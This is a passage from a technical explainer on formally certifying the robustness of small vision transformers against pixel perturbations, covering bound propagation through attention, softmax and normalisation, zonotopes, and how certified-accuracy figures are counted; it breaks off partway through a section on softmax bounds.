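# Certified robustness of small vision transformers

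## What a robustness certificate for a vision transformer says

Neural network image classifiers can change their answer when someone alters a picture too slightly to see. Researchers study a network's resistance to such alterations either by attacking it and counting how often the attack fails, or by trying to prove that no attack of a given size can succeed. Such a proof, for one network and one image, is called a robustness certificate, and a program that searches for these proofs is called a verifier.

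The first verifiers handled simpler networks than the transformer, the design behind today's language models. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presented the first verification algorithm for transformers and tested it on models that classify the sentiment of a text. A vision transformer (ViT) applies the same design to images. It turns square pieces of the image into vectors and processes them with attention layers. The vision transformers in the verification literature are small, with one to a few layers, and they classify images from three standard collections: MNIST (handwritten digits, 28 × 28 grey pixels), Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing in the same format) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, such as ships and frogs).

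### From image patches to class scores

A CIFAR-10 picture has three colour values at each of its 32 × 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers in all, which verification studies scale to lie between 0 and 1. The model first cuts the picture into square image patches. If each patch is 8 × 8 pixels, there are 16 patches of 192 numbers each. A linear embedding (one matrix multiplication plus a constant vector) then turns each patch into a shorter vector of, say, 32 numbers, called a token. The model usually adds a fixed vector to each token to mark its position in the picture.

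Attention comes next, and it is the step that mixes tokens with one another. Three learned matrices turn each token hᵢ into a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. For every pair of tokens the model computes a score from the query of one and the key of the other,

sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d,

where d is the length of the query vector. The softmax function then converts the scores of token i into weights:

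aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(sᵢₗ).

The weights are positive and add up to one. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the first score rises to 2.5, the weights become 0.77, 0.17 and 0.06, so changing one score changes every weight in the row. The output of attention for token i is the weighted sum of the values, Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ. Most models run several of these computations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. A last matrix maps the output of the heads back to the length of a token, and the residual connection adds the result to the old token.

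After attention, each token passes separately through two linear layers with a ReLU between them, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A second residual connection adds the result back to the token. Many transformers also normalise each token by subtracting the mean of its entries, dividing by the square root of their variance plus a tiny constant, and applying a learned scale and shift. GPT-2, the language model used as a test case in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026), normalises before attention. The text classifiers verified in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) normalise after each residual connection, and the one-block image models in *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) do not normalise. Finally, the model pools the tokens into a single vector, and a linear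 layer turns that vector into ten class scores. The model predicts the class with the highest score.

Nonlinear steps are harder for a verifier to handle than linear ones. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) lists the nonlinear operations in its vision transformers: ReLU, products of two varying quantities, division, squares, square roots and exponentials. The exponentials and some of the divisions come from softmax, and the squares and square roots come from normalisation. Products are the most numerous. With 16 tokens and four heads of length 8, one attention layer multiplies queries by keys 8,192 times and attention weights by values another 8,192 times, and both factors in each product depend on the picture. An ordinary ReLU network has no such products because it multiplies only by fixed weights.

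### The property

Let fₜ(x) be the score of the correct class t for an image x, and fᵣ(x) the score of a rival class r. The difference fₜ(x) − fᵣ(x) is the margin over that rival. For an original image x₀ and a perturbation radius ε, the property that Shi and colleagues and most others in the field try to prove is this:

for every x that differs from x₀ by at most ε in every pixel value, the smallest of the margins fₜ(x) − fᵣ(x), taken over all rivals r ≠ t, is positive.

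The permitted images form a box around x₀. All pixel values may change at once, each up or down independently of the others. A radius of 1/255 is one brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image file. With three options for each of 3,072 values, this radius allows up to 3³⁰⁷² different files, a number with 1,466 digits. The property also covers all the real-valued images in between, so nobody can check the images one at a time.

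Papers define the class t differently. Shi and colleagues use the true label, so an image the model misclassifies fails immediately, because x₀ itself lies in the box. Liu and colleagues use the class the model predicts for the unperturbed input, so a wrong but stable answer can pass. Both properties are reasonable, but a count of certificates also measures accuracy only when t is the true label.

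A certificate holds for one image, one set of trained weights and one ε, and gives no guarantee for other images. It does not cover changes outside the box that ε defines around the image, such as adversarial patches, which are small regions whose pixels an attacker may set freely.

### Bound propagation

Bound propagation avoids the impossible search through the box by calculating guaranteed limits through the network, one operation at a time. In the simplest version, interval bound propagation (IBP), the verifier keeps a lower and an upper limit for every value in the network. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) reports that this takes about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network. At a linear layer, the verifier passes the midpoints of the intervals through as usual and multiplies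 the half-widths by the absolute values of the weights. IBP needs so little computation because it ignores every relationship between values. Suppose that over the whole box the correct class scores between 3 and 7 and a rival between 2 and 6, and that the rival is always exactly one point behind. The true margin is 1 everywhere, but the worst case from the intervals alone is 3 − 6 = −3, so the proof fails. The method CROWN uses linear functions of the input as limits instead of fixed numbers. It produces a bound of the form "margin ≥ A · x + b", with one coefficient in A for each pixel value. The smallest value of the right-hand side over the box is A · x₀ − ε‖A‖₁ + b, where ‖A‖₁ is the sum of the absolute coefficients. Whatever the two scores have in common cancels before the worst case is calculated, so a verifier with exact linear expressions for the scores in the example would recover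 the margin of 1. Such exact expressions are generally unavailable for real networks, because each nonlinear operation, including the products and the softmax inside attention, needs its own upper and lower linear limits, with some gap between them.

The same cancellation explains why two versions of the final test differ. *Faith* (2022), which describes a system for running transformer verification on graphics processors, requires the lower bound of the correct score to exceed the upper bound of every other score. That condition is sufficient for a certificate but stricter than necessary. Gowal and colleagues, using plain intervals, had already avoided some of this looseness by merging the last linear layer with the subtraction of the two scores and bounding the difference directly.

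### Soundness, completeness and failed proofs

A verifier is sound if it never certifies an image for which a successful attack exists. Bound propagation is sound by design because it certifies an image only when a guaranteed lower limit on the margin is above zero, which means the margin is too. Given enough time, a complete verifier either proves that the property holds or finds a counterexample. Bound propagation on its own is incomplete. Gowal and colleagues cite satisfiability solvers and mixed-integer programming as complete methods, and point out that both require exhaustive enumeration in the worst case.

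A failed proof does not show that an attack exists. Suppose the smallest margin anywhere in the box is 0.4 and the verifier's lower limit is −1.4. The image is robust at this radius, but the verifier cannot certify it, because a limit of −1.4 is also consistent with a true smallest margin of −1. Liu and colleagues call such cases false alarms and attribute them to the error that accumulates as a verifier approximates successive nonlinear operations. Ataei notes that attention verifiers as a group offer no guarantee on how far their bounds lie from the true worst case, so a user who gets a weak certificate cannot tell whether the method is loose or the model is fragile.

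Ataei proves that computing the exact worst case for a single attention head is NP-hard when the query varies and the tokens range over boxes, even with only two tokens. With a fixed query, the computation takes polynomial time. Perturbing the whole image changes every token and therefore every query, so image classifiers fall under the NP-hard case. NP-hardness concerns the worst instances, so it does not rule out computing exact answers for particular small ones.

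In practice, a verifier proves the property, finds a counterexample, or fails to decide. At the 2026 edition of the yearly International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), a tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample, nothing for "unknown" or a timeout, and lost 150 points for a wrong answer (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). When two tools disagreed, the organisers placed the burden of proof on the one that reported a violation, because it could settle the matter by producing the image that caused the violation.

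Under that rule, a false proof goes unpunished if nobody finds a counterexample. In 2023, the team behind the verifier Marabou reported proofs for 100% of the instances in a vision transformer benchmark. No participant could refute any of them, but the result later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) describe the episode in *SoundnessBench*, a test they built for such errors. They trained 26 networks, including vision transformers, to misclassify 206 chosen images inside the permitted boxes while resisting attack elsewhere. They kept the wrong class only slightly ahead so that standard attacks would miss these images. Any verifier that certifies one of these boxes has a bug. The test exposed bugs in Marabou and in two other leading tools, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. Even when a method is sound on paper, its certificates are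 therefore weaker evidence until someone has tested the code.

The proofs assume exact real numbers, but graphics processors round, which leaves another, smaller gap between paper and code. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi say that their reported certificates come from ordinary floating-point runs. They checked the Fashion-MNIST margins at ε = 0.02 and found no positive one below 0.0001, the range where rounding could most easily flip a verdict. Rounding can also make a counterexample look valid when it isn't. The 2026 competition required every submitted image to lie exactly inside the box, but if the network's output on that image broke the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the organisers did not use it to overturn another tool's proof.

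### What an attack can and cannot establish

The standard attack in this literature is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts somewhere in the box, works out which way each pixel value should move to shrink the margin, takes a small step, moves any value that has left the box back to its edge, and repeats. If the margin drops below zero, no sound verifier can certify the image. If it never does, that is only weak evidence that the image is robust. Gowal and colleagues give an example in which PGD, after 200 steps from each of 10 random starts at ε = 0.1, failed to change a small convolutional network's classification of a handwritten eight. Exhaustive search found an image in the same box that the network classified as a two.

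Certified accuracy is the share of all test images that the model classifies correctly and a verifier proves robust at a given ε. Accuracy under a PGD attack at the same ε is an upper limit on it, and the true robust accuracy lies between the two. The gap between them is the share of images whose robustness is still undecided. It can only narrow as stronger attacks lower the PGD figure and better sound verifiers raise certified accuracy. PGD accuracy by itself measures only resistance to that attack with the number of steps and restarts used.

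The upper limit can also reveal incorrect proofs. In a comparison on the first 100 MNIST test images, with a nine-layer network and ε = 0.015, Shi and colleagues noticed that an earlier paper had reported 96 verified images. PGD attacks showed that at most 92 could be verified, so at least four of the proofs had to be wrong.

### Four denominators

"Percent certified" can mean several things, and the differences are large enough to reverse a comparison.

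In the strict sense, certified accuracy is the number of certified images divided by the number of all test images. Gowal and colleagues calculate it this way for their convolutional networks, using all 10,000 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10. When their exact solver runs out of time on an image, they try a looser linear relaxation, and they count the image as attackable only if that also fails. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi use the same calculation on a sample for their models with a full transformer block. They take the first 100 evaluation images for each of five training runs and count misclassified images as uncertified. Certified accuracy calculated this way cannot exceed the model's ordinary accuracy. Their grey-scale CIFAR-10 model classifies 34.6% of images correctly, so its certified accuracy can be at most 34.6% with any verifier.

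For their simpler attention models on MNIST, the same two researchers calculate the certified share of correctly classified images only, not of all images. This barely changes the result for their model that separates zeros from ones, which is right 99.2% of the time. Their model for all ten digits is right 87.5% of the time, so the calculation overstates its certified accuracy by about a seventh.

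Shi and colleagues compare verifiers on a filtered set of hard images. They first run plain CROWN on their CIFAR-10 models and discard every image it certifies, so plain CROWN scores zero on the filtered set by construction. They also discard every image that PGD attacks successfully, and keep at most 100 of the rest. This left 67, 92, 72 and 69 images for their four vision transformers.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi run synthetic trials, which use no photographs. They generate small attention problems at random, 600 for each setting in their main sweep, and report the share they can certify. This rate is useful for comparing two ways of bounding softmax, but it can't be converted into accuracy on any image collection.

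The figures can differ widely, as an invented example shows. A model correctly classifies 600 of 1,000 test images. CROWN proves 300 of these robust, PGD finds adversarial examples for 200, and 100 are left. A stronger verifier proves everything CROWN can, plus 50 of the remaining 100. The model's certified accuracy is therefore 35% (350 of 1,000), while its filtered score is 50% (50 of 100). The second column of figures describes a far more fragile model with the same filtered score.

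| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Test images | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Correctly classified | 600 | 600 |
| Proved by CROWN at once | 300 | 20 |
| Broken by PGD | 200 | 480 |
| Filtered instances | 100 | 100 |
| Filtered instances proved | 50 | 50 |
| Score on filtered instances | 50% | 50% |
| Share of correctly classified images proved | 58.3% | 11.7% |
| Certified accuracy | 35% | 7% |
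| Upper limit from PGD | 40% | 12% |

A reader cannot calculate certified accuracy from the filtered score without knowing how many images CROWN proved at the start. Small samples also add noise. For example, a rate of 50% over 100 images has a standard error of about five percentage points.

### Why the models and radii are so small

According to *Faith*, running a transformer takes milliseconds, while verifying the same model takes seconds. Methods that split a problem into many cases take much longer. Shi and colleagues allow theirs up to 300 seconds per image, so the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 could occupy one graphics processor for almost 35 days. This is one reason so many results rest on about a hundred images.

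Depth also tends to loosen the bounds. To put linear bounds around a nonlinear operation, a verifier needs the range of the operation's inputs. That range comes from earlier bounds, which are already somewhat loose, so, as Shi and colleagues explain, the looseness tends to grow from layer to layer. A model can be fast, accurate and robust and still have too many layers for the final lower bound to stay above zero.

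The radius matters for much the same reason, because a wider box means wider ranges at every step. The radius that can be verified also depends on how the model was trained. Networks with only ordinary training are so easy to fool that Shi and colleagues consider formal verification impossible unless ε is much smaller than 1/255. They therefore train their CIFAR-10 models on images perturbed by PGD, with ε = 1/255 for both training and verification. On MNIST, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi use radii from 0.02 to 0.05, or roughly 5 to 13 brightness steps. On grey-scale CIFAR-10 they use smaller radii of 0.005 and 0.01, which are between one and three steps.

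## How bounds travel from pixels through attention

A perturbation of the whole image starts as a box in which every pixel value can move by ε in either direction. The patch embedding is linear, and so are the maps from tokens to queries, keys and values if the model does not normalise its tokens before attention. A verifier can therefore multiply the matrices together and write each coordinate of a query as a weighted sum of the pixel values in one image patch, plus a constant. If w is the list of weights, the coordinate can move by at most ε‖w‖₁. This bound is exact, because the coordinate moves by that amount when every pixel with a positive weight rises by ε and every pixel with a negative weight falls by ε.

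Each range is exact, but intervals don't record how coordinates depend on each other. If two coordinates of the same key have weights w and −w, their sum never changes, yet interval arithmetic allows it to change by up to 2ε‖w‖₁ in either direction. Attention multiplies and exponentiates these quantities, so the bounds soon become loose.

### Intervals through one attention head

An invented example shows how fast intervals widen. A CIFAR-10 image cut into 8 × 8 patches gives 16 tokens, each computed from 192 pixel values. Suppose one attention head has 16 coordinates, and the weights from pixels to each coordinate average 0.05 in absolute value, so their absolute values sum to 9.6. Suppose also that every coordinate of every query, key and value equals 1 for the original image. Each attention score is then 16/√16 = 4, and each of the 16 attention weights in a row is 1/16 = 0.0625.

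At ε = 1/255, each coordinate can move by h = 9.6/255 ≈ 0.038. The verifier multiplies two intervals by calculating the four products of their endpoints and keeping the smallest and largest. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi describe this method as a simple fallback for bounding scores. Here, the product of a query coordinate and a key coordinate lies between 0.926 and 1.077. Adding 16 such products and dividing by 4 gives a score between 3.70 and 4.31. The independent intervals for a token's 16 scores form its score box.

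An attention weight is smallest when its own score is at the bottom of the interval and the other 15 are at the top, and largest in the opposite case. The interval is 16h ≈ 0.602 wide, so the limits are

1 / (1 + 15e^0.602) ≈ 0.035 and 1 / (1 + 15e^−0.602) ≈ 0.109.

At ε = 8/255 the score interval is eight times as wide as at the lower radius. Because softmax exponentiates the scores, the ratio of the largest possible exponential to the smallest grows much faster, from 1.8 to 124.

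| Quantity | Original image | ε = 1/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query, key or value coordinate | 1 | 0.962 to 1.038 | 0.699 to 1.301 |
| One query-key product | 1 | 0.926 to 1.077 | 0.488 to 1.693 |
| Attention score | 4 | 3.70 to 4.31 | 1.95 to 6.77 |
| Exponential of the score | 54.6 | 40.6 to 74.2 | 7.05 to 873 |
| Attention weight | 0.0625 | 0.035 to 0.109 | 0.0005 to 0.89 |
| Output coordinate, from the intervals above | 1 | 0.54 to 1.80 | 0.006 to 18.6 |
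| Output coordinate, using weights that add up to one | 1 | 0.962 to 1.038 | 0.699 to 1.301 |

The last two rows describe the same quantity. The output of attention is a weighted average of the values, so it can't leave their range. Interval arithmetic doesn't account for the weights adding up to one. It therefore allows all 16 weights to be 0.89 at once, which gives an upper bound of 18.6 for an output that can never exceed 1.301.

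The range of the attention weight is also wider than it should be. To give token j a weight of 0.89, every coordinate of the query would have to be 1.301 when it multiplies key j and 0.699 when it multiplies any other key, which is impossible because both multiplications use the same query. If the calculation accounts for this, two scores in the same row can differ by at most 8h(1 + h), which is 0.31 at ε = 1/255 and 3.1 at ε = 8/255. The attention weight then lies between 0.047 and 0.084 at the lower radius, and between 0.003 and 0.61 at the higher one.

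The second of these ranges is still very wide, and for some weight matrices the attention weight can actually vary that much. If the key weights are the query weights with their signs reversed, an image in the box can raise the query and key j to their upper limits while lowering all the other keys, and the attention weight reaches 0.61. No verifier can remove that part of the width, because it comes from the model's own behavior.

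### Two planes below and two above

To keep track of shared queries and shared pixels, a verifier needs bounds on a product that are linear in its two factors. Let x lie between l_x and u_x, and y between l_y and u_y. Over this rectangle the product xy forms a saddle-shaped surface, and four planes bound it closely. Two of them lie below the surface:

L₁ = l_y·x + l_x·y − l_x·l_y

L₂ = u_y·x + u_x·y − u_x·u_y

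and two lie above it:

U₁ = u_y·x + l_x·y − l_x·u_y

U₂ = l_y·x + u_x·y − u_x·l_y.

Since x ≥ l_x and y ≥ l_y, the product (x − l_x)(y − l_y) is at least 0, and multiplying out this inequality gives xy ≥ L₁. The other three planes follow in the same way from the other pairs of endpoints.

These linear bounds entered transformer verification through a 2020 paper by Shi and colleagues, who used L₁ as the lower bound and U₁ as the upper bound. An earlier method for recurrent networks searched for suitable planes by gradient descent, which Shi and colleagues considered too slow for the many products in attention. The closed-form formulas need only a few arithmetic operations per product.

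In the example, these planes recover what the intervals lost. Let q be one coordinate of the query, and kⱼ and kₗ the matching coordinates of two keys. To find how far the product qkⱼ can exceed qkₗ, the verifier subtracts the lower plane for qkₗ from the upper plane for qkⱼ. With all coordinates between 1 − h and 1 + h, the result is

qkⱼ − qkₗ ≤ 2h(q − 1 + h) + (1 − h)(kⱼ − kₗ).

The right-hand side is at most 2h(1 + h), whereas interval bounds allow 4h. Summing 2h(1 + h) over the 16 coordinates and dividing by 4 gives 8h(1 + h), the same limit found above by treating the query as shared.

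The planes still leave a gap, and the one between xy and L₁ is exactly (x − l_x)(y − l_y). It is zero along two edges of the rectangle and largest at the opposite corner, where it equals the product of the two interval widths. If ε doubles, both widths double and the largest gap quadruples. For a query-key product in the example, the largest gap is 0.006 at ε = 1/255 and 0.36 at ε = 8/255.

L₁ touches the surface at the corner where both factors are smallest, L₂ at the corner where both are largest. Any weighted average of two valid lower bounds is also a valid lower bound, so the verifier can use

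αL₁ + (1 − α)L₂, with α between 0 and 1,

and, with a separate parameter, the same kind of average of U₁ and U₂. Written out, the lower plane is

xy ≥ [αl_y + (1 − α)u_y]·x + [αl_x + (1 − α)u_x]·y − αl_x·l_y − (1 − α)u_x·u_y.

L₁ and L₂ have the same value at the centre of the rectangle, so changing α only tilts the plane around that point. Suppose x lies between 1 and 3 and y between 2 and 4. At the centre, the true product is 6 and both lower planes give 5. At the upper corner, the true product is 12 and the lower bound is 8 with α = 1, 10 with α = ½ and 12 with α = 0. At the lower corner, the true product is 2 and the same values of α give 2, 0 and −2, so a larger α now gives a tighter bound.

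In 2020 planes were judged by their total gap over the rectangle, and by that measure every α is equally good. But the total gap does not reflect how the rest of the network uses the product, so the 2024 paper by Shi and colleagues added the interpolation to α-CROWN, which adjusts α to raise the final lower bound on the margin. The attention layer with 16 tokens and four heads described earlier has 32,768 of these parameters, one for the lower plane and one for the upper plane of each product.

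### Softmax in parts

The attention layer then applies softmax to the scores. The standard approach, from the 2020 paper, bounds softmax one operation at a time. The verifier bounds the exponential of each score, adds the exponentials, bounds the reciprocal of the sum, and then multiplies each exponential by that reciprocal. Shi and colleagues found it awkward to bound a quotient directly, so this method replaces the division with another product, which the existing planes can bound.

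The exponential curve bends upwards. A straight line joining two of its points therefore lies above the curve between them, and a tangent lies below it everywhere. If the score s lies between l and u, this gives

e^t(1 + s − t) ≤ e^s ≤ e^l + (s − l)(e^u − e^l)/(u − l)

for any tangent point t. How much this costs depends on the width of the interval. At the midpoint of the score interval in the example, the upper line is 4.6% above the true exponential when ε = 1/255. When ε = 8/255 the line gives 440 and the true value is 78.

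Adding the exponentials is a linear step, so it doesn't loosen the bounds further. The reciprocal of a positive number also bends upwards, so the verifier again uses a connecting line above and a tangent below. It must first ensure that the lower bound on the sum is positive. A tangent to the exponential is negative at the left end of the interval, l, if the tangent point is above l + 1, so a verifier that relies on the tangent for this bound has to keep the tangent point below l + 1.

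Each exponential appears twice in its attention weight, once as the numerator and once in the sum that divides it. Intervals lose this connection too. At ε = 8/255, interval arithmetic divides a numerator of up to 873 by a sum that may be as small as 113, which gives an upper limit of 7.7 for an attention weight. The correct limit for the same score box is 0.89. Linear bounds retain part of the connection because they express both the numerator and the sum as linear functions of the same pixels, so a change in a pixel affects both. They lose the rest because each exponential has its own upper and lower line, and the resulting bounds on the 16 weights can allow weights that don't add up to one.

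Several later methods address this weakness. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tightens the bounds on softmax and uses existing bound propagation for the products in attention. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi solve the softmax problem exactly for given lower and upper bounds on the attention scores.

### Values, residuals, normalisation and ReLU

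The attention weights multiply the values. Both factors depend on the picture, so the verifier applies the same four planes, with an attention weight as x and a value coordinate as y. The gap in each product can be as large as the two widths multiplied together, and each output coordinate adds up 16 products. With the attention weights from the table, those gaps could total about 0.09 at ε = 1/255 and 8.6 at ε = 8/255, almost a hundred times as much.

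The output matrix and the residual connection are linear. With intervals, the residual connection adds the width of the old token to the width of the attention output. With linear functions, a pixel's opposing effects on the old token and the attention output offset each other before the verifier takes the worst case.

Normalisation is harder to bound because, although subtracting the mean is linear, dividing by the standard deviation takes several steps. The verifier bounds the square of each deviation from the mean, averages the squares and adds the small constant. It then bounds the square root, bounds the reciprocal of the root and multiplies each deviation by the result. The square bends upwards, so the connecting line bounds it from above and a tangent bounds it from below. The square root bends downwards, so the tangent is the upper bound and the connecting line is the lower one. The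 verifier bounds the final multiplication with the planes for products.

In layer normalisation, the same deviations again appear in both the numerator and the denominator. Suppose all deviations in a token are 1 or −1, and each can change in size by up to 0.3. Interval bounds put the standard deviation between 0.7 and 1.3, so a deviation of 1 becomes a normalised entry between 0.54 and 1.86. If the perturbation scales all the deviations equally, however, the normalised entry stays at 1. When each deviation can change by 1, the lower bound on the variance is zero, and only the small constant added to the variance keeps the reciprocal of the standard deviation finite. With a constant of 0.00001, that reciprocal could be as large as 316.

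Some published models avoid this difficulty by design. The text classifiers of Liu and colleagues normalise without calculating a variance, so their normalisation is linear, and the one-block image models mentioned earlier skip normalisation. A bound that works well on these models may be much looser on one that divides by a standard deviation.

The two linear layers that follow need only a bound for the ReLU between them. Only when the input z of a ReLU can have either sign, with l < 0 < u, does the verifier have to approximate:

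αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with α between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the curve. A common rule minimises the area between the two lines by setting the lower line's slope α to 1 if the positive part of the interval is longer than the negative part, and to 0 otherwise. For an interval from −1 to 3, the area is 2 with slope 1 and 6 with slope 0.

### From the margin back to the pixels

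With a lower and an upper linear bound for every nonlinear operation, the verifier can start at the margin and work backwards. The margin is a linear function of the last layer's values, and the verifier replaces each value with a bound in terms of the values one step earlier. A value with a positive coefficient gets its lower bound, because the aim is to find the smallest possible margin. A value with a negative coefficient gets its upper bound. If layer i satisfies a̲ᵢxᵢ₋₁ + b̲ᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ a̅ᵢxᵢ₋₁ + b̅ᵢ, and Aᵢ₊ and Aᵢ₋ contain the positive and negative coefficients in Aᵢ, the update is

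Aᵢ₋₁ = Aᵢ₊a̲ᵢ + Aᵢ₋a̅ᵢ,

and the constant c increases by Aᵢ₊b̲ᵢ + Aᵢ₋b̅ᵢ. At a linear layer the lower and upper bounds coincide with the layer itself, so the substitution is exact. At a product, the coefficients of the plane divide the dependence between the two factors, for instance a query coordinate and a key coordinate, and the process continues through each of them to the pixels.

The substitution ends with margin ≥ A·x + c for every image x in the box, and the worst case over the box is the CROWN limit from before,

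A·x₀ − ε‖A‖₁ + c.

A network with two pixels is small enough to follow by hand. Let both pixels be 0.5 in the original image, with ε = 0.1, and let

z₁ = 20x₁ − 9,

z₂ = 10x₁ + 10x₂ − 9,

margin = 2·ReLU(z₁) − 3·ReLU(z₂) + 7.

Both z₁ and z₂ lie between −1 and 3, so both ReLU outputs lie between 0 and 3. The interval lower bound on the margin is 0 − 9 + 7 = −2, which is negative, so the proof fails.

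For backward substitution, the verifier needs a lower bound on ReLU(z₁), which has a positive coefficient, and an upper bound on ReLU(z₂), which has a negative one. The area rule gives ReLU(z₁) ≥ z₁, and the connecting line gives ReLU(z₂) ≤ 0.75z₂ + 0.75. Substituting both, and then the definitions of z₁ and z₂, leaves

margin ≥ 17.5x₁ − 22.5x₂ + 7.

The right-hand side is 4.5 at the original image. The absolute coefficients add up to 40, so the perturbation can lower this value by at most 4. The margin is therefore at least 0.5, so the verifier can issue a certificate.

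The intervals failed because they combined the smallest ReLU(z₁) with the largest ReLU(z₂). Both depend on x₁, and no image in the box produces the two extremes together. The true smallest margin is 2.5, so the linear bound is still loose. Part of the gap comes from the choice of slope. With slope 0 for ReLU(z₁), the bound falls back to −2. With slope 0.5625, the coefficient of x₁ becomes zero and the bound rises to 1.375. The area rule set the slope to 1 based on that ReLU alone, whereas α-CROWN adjusts the slopes and the parameters of the product planes according to their effect on the final bound.

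If the perturbation is limited in another norm, such as Euclidean distance, the final formula uses the matching dual norm instead of the sum of absolute coefficients, as the 2020 paper sets out for perturbed word vectors. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also clip the box so that no pixel value falls below 0 or rises above 1. They take the lower limit of each pixel with a positive coefficient and the upper limit of each pixel with a negative one. On MNIST, where most of the background is black, clipping halves the range of many pixels.

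The verifier can obtain the ranges l and u for a nonlinear operation by treating its inputs as the outputs of a shorter network and running the same substitution from there. It has to do this in advance, once for each layer that feeds a nonlinear operation. Attention makes these extra runs require much more computation, because every output token depends on every input token. In 2020 Shi and colleagues therefore propagated bounds forward inside attention, combining linear bounds on the queries, keys and values as functions of the perturbed input. For the other layers they used backward substitution, which is slower but gives tighter bounds. For an input of n tokens, this reduces the computation in the backward part by a factor of about n. Shi and colleagues report that the bounds remain comparably tight and are much tighter than those from interval bound propagation.

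### Refining the product bounds

Liu and colleagues (2026) approach the two pairs of planes from another direction. Their method, BuFFeT, begins with the observation that the larger of L₁ and L₂ at each point is a better lower bound than either plane alone. The larger of two functions is not linear, but a ReLU can express it:

max(L₁, L₂) = L₁ + ReLU(L₂ − L₁).

The verifier can then apply the usual ReLU lower bound with a slope α between 0 and 1, which gives (1 − α)L₁ + αL₂. This is the 2024 paper's interpolation with α and 1 − α exchanged, so the available planes are the same. With the ReLU form, the verifier can also reuse methods for choosing ReLU slopes, and Liu and colleagues test two of them.

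Their rule-based version applies the area rule to the range of L₂ − L₁ to choose between the two planes. If both factors vary independently over their intervals, that range is always symmetric around zero and the rule favours neither plane. The rule can only favour one when the verifier calculates the range from linear functions of the input. The other version optimises α by gradient descent and stops once the lower bound on the margin is positive. In one of their examples, the verifier can't prove the property with the fixed planes of 2020 but proves it with the optimised planes after about 800 steps.

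The experiments cover ten text classifiers with one to six layers, trained on film reviews and Yelp reviews, with 140 verification tasks for each. They perturb one word vector at a time and measure the largest radius the verifier can prove. The rule increases this radius by a factor of up to 1.8 over the 2020 method in six-layer models, and optimisation increases it by a factor of up to 3.6. One-layer models show little or no improvement. Optimisation is slow, averaging 974 seconds for the six-layer film-review model, compared with 11 seconds for the 2020 method. In a smaller test at a fixed radius on a three-layer model, optimisation improved the margin bound by only 0.5% on average.

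None of these experiments used images, so the results may not carry over to vision transformers. When only one word changes, most products of queries and keys in the first layer have at least one constant factor, and the planes are exact for those products. Tilting them therefore gains little, which would help to explain the weak results with one layer. Perturbing all pixels makes both factors vary in every first-layer product, so better planes could matter more in a one-layer vision transformer than in a one-layer text classifier. The experiments also used the 2020 method with fixed planes as the baseline, so the factors of 1.8 and 3.6 do not measure an improvement over α-CROWN, which already optimises the same interpolation.

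### Zonotopes

DeepT, published by Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues in 2021 as *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers*, instead uses zonotopes, which describe each value in the network as a centre plus multiples of shared noise symbols. Each symbol can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. For a pixel box, each pixel starts as its original value plus ε times its own symbol. Linear layers only combine coefficients. Two values that depend on the same pixel contain the same symbol, so the representation preserves this dependence until the verifier computes a range.

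A product creates terms in which two symbols multiply each other, and a zonotope has no place for them. The usual remedy is to bound these terms and put a new symbol in their place. In the example with 16 tokens, a query coordinate 1 + he₁ times a key coordinate 1 + he₂ becomes

1 + he₁ + he₂ + h²e₃,

where e₃ is new. At ε = 8/255 this gives a range from 0.31 to 1.69, which is wider than the 0.49 to 1.69 from intervals. The advantage appears in the next step. When the verifier subtracts two scores that share a query, the symbol e₁ cancels, and the largest possible difference is again 8h(1 + h), the same as with the planes.

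A zonotope uses the same coefficients for its upper and lower limits, whereas linear bound propagation can give each its own slope. A zonotope also gains noise symbols as it passes through the network. A CIFAR-10 image starts with 3,072, and if each of the 16,384 products in an attention layer with four heads added one, they would soon take up most of the verifier's time and memory. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022) write in *Are Transformers More Robust?* that DeepT improves speed and precision by reducing the number of noise symbols and by requiring softmax weights to add up to one, a constraint that the intervals in the example lacked. Liu and colleagues describe DeepT's representation as a new "multi-norm" zonotope.

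Liao, Cheng and colleagues describe both DeepT and the 2020 method as work on sentiment classification. Shi and colleagues later ran DeepT on CIFAR-10 vision transformers in their 2024 paper, as a baseline for branch-and-bound.

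## Tighter softmax bounds and results on one-block models

Bounding softmax one operation at a time loses the most precision when the attention scores vary widely. Suppose a token has two scores whose difference can be anything from −2 to 2. Its first attention weight then lies between 0.119 and 0.881, and equals 0.5 when the scores are equal. For equal scores, the standard linear bounds allow any weight from 0.206 to 0.912. This upper limit is looser than the constant bound of 0.881, which holds across the whole range of scores.

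*Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, the 2023 paper by Wei and colleagues, offers an explanation. It writes the first weight as

a₁ = 1 / (1 + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ − s₁)), summed over the other tokens j.

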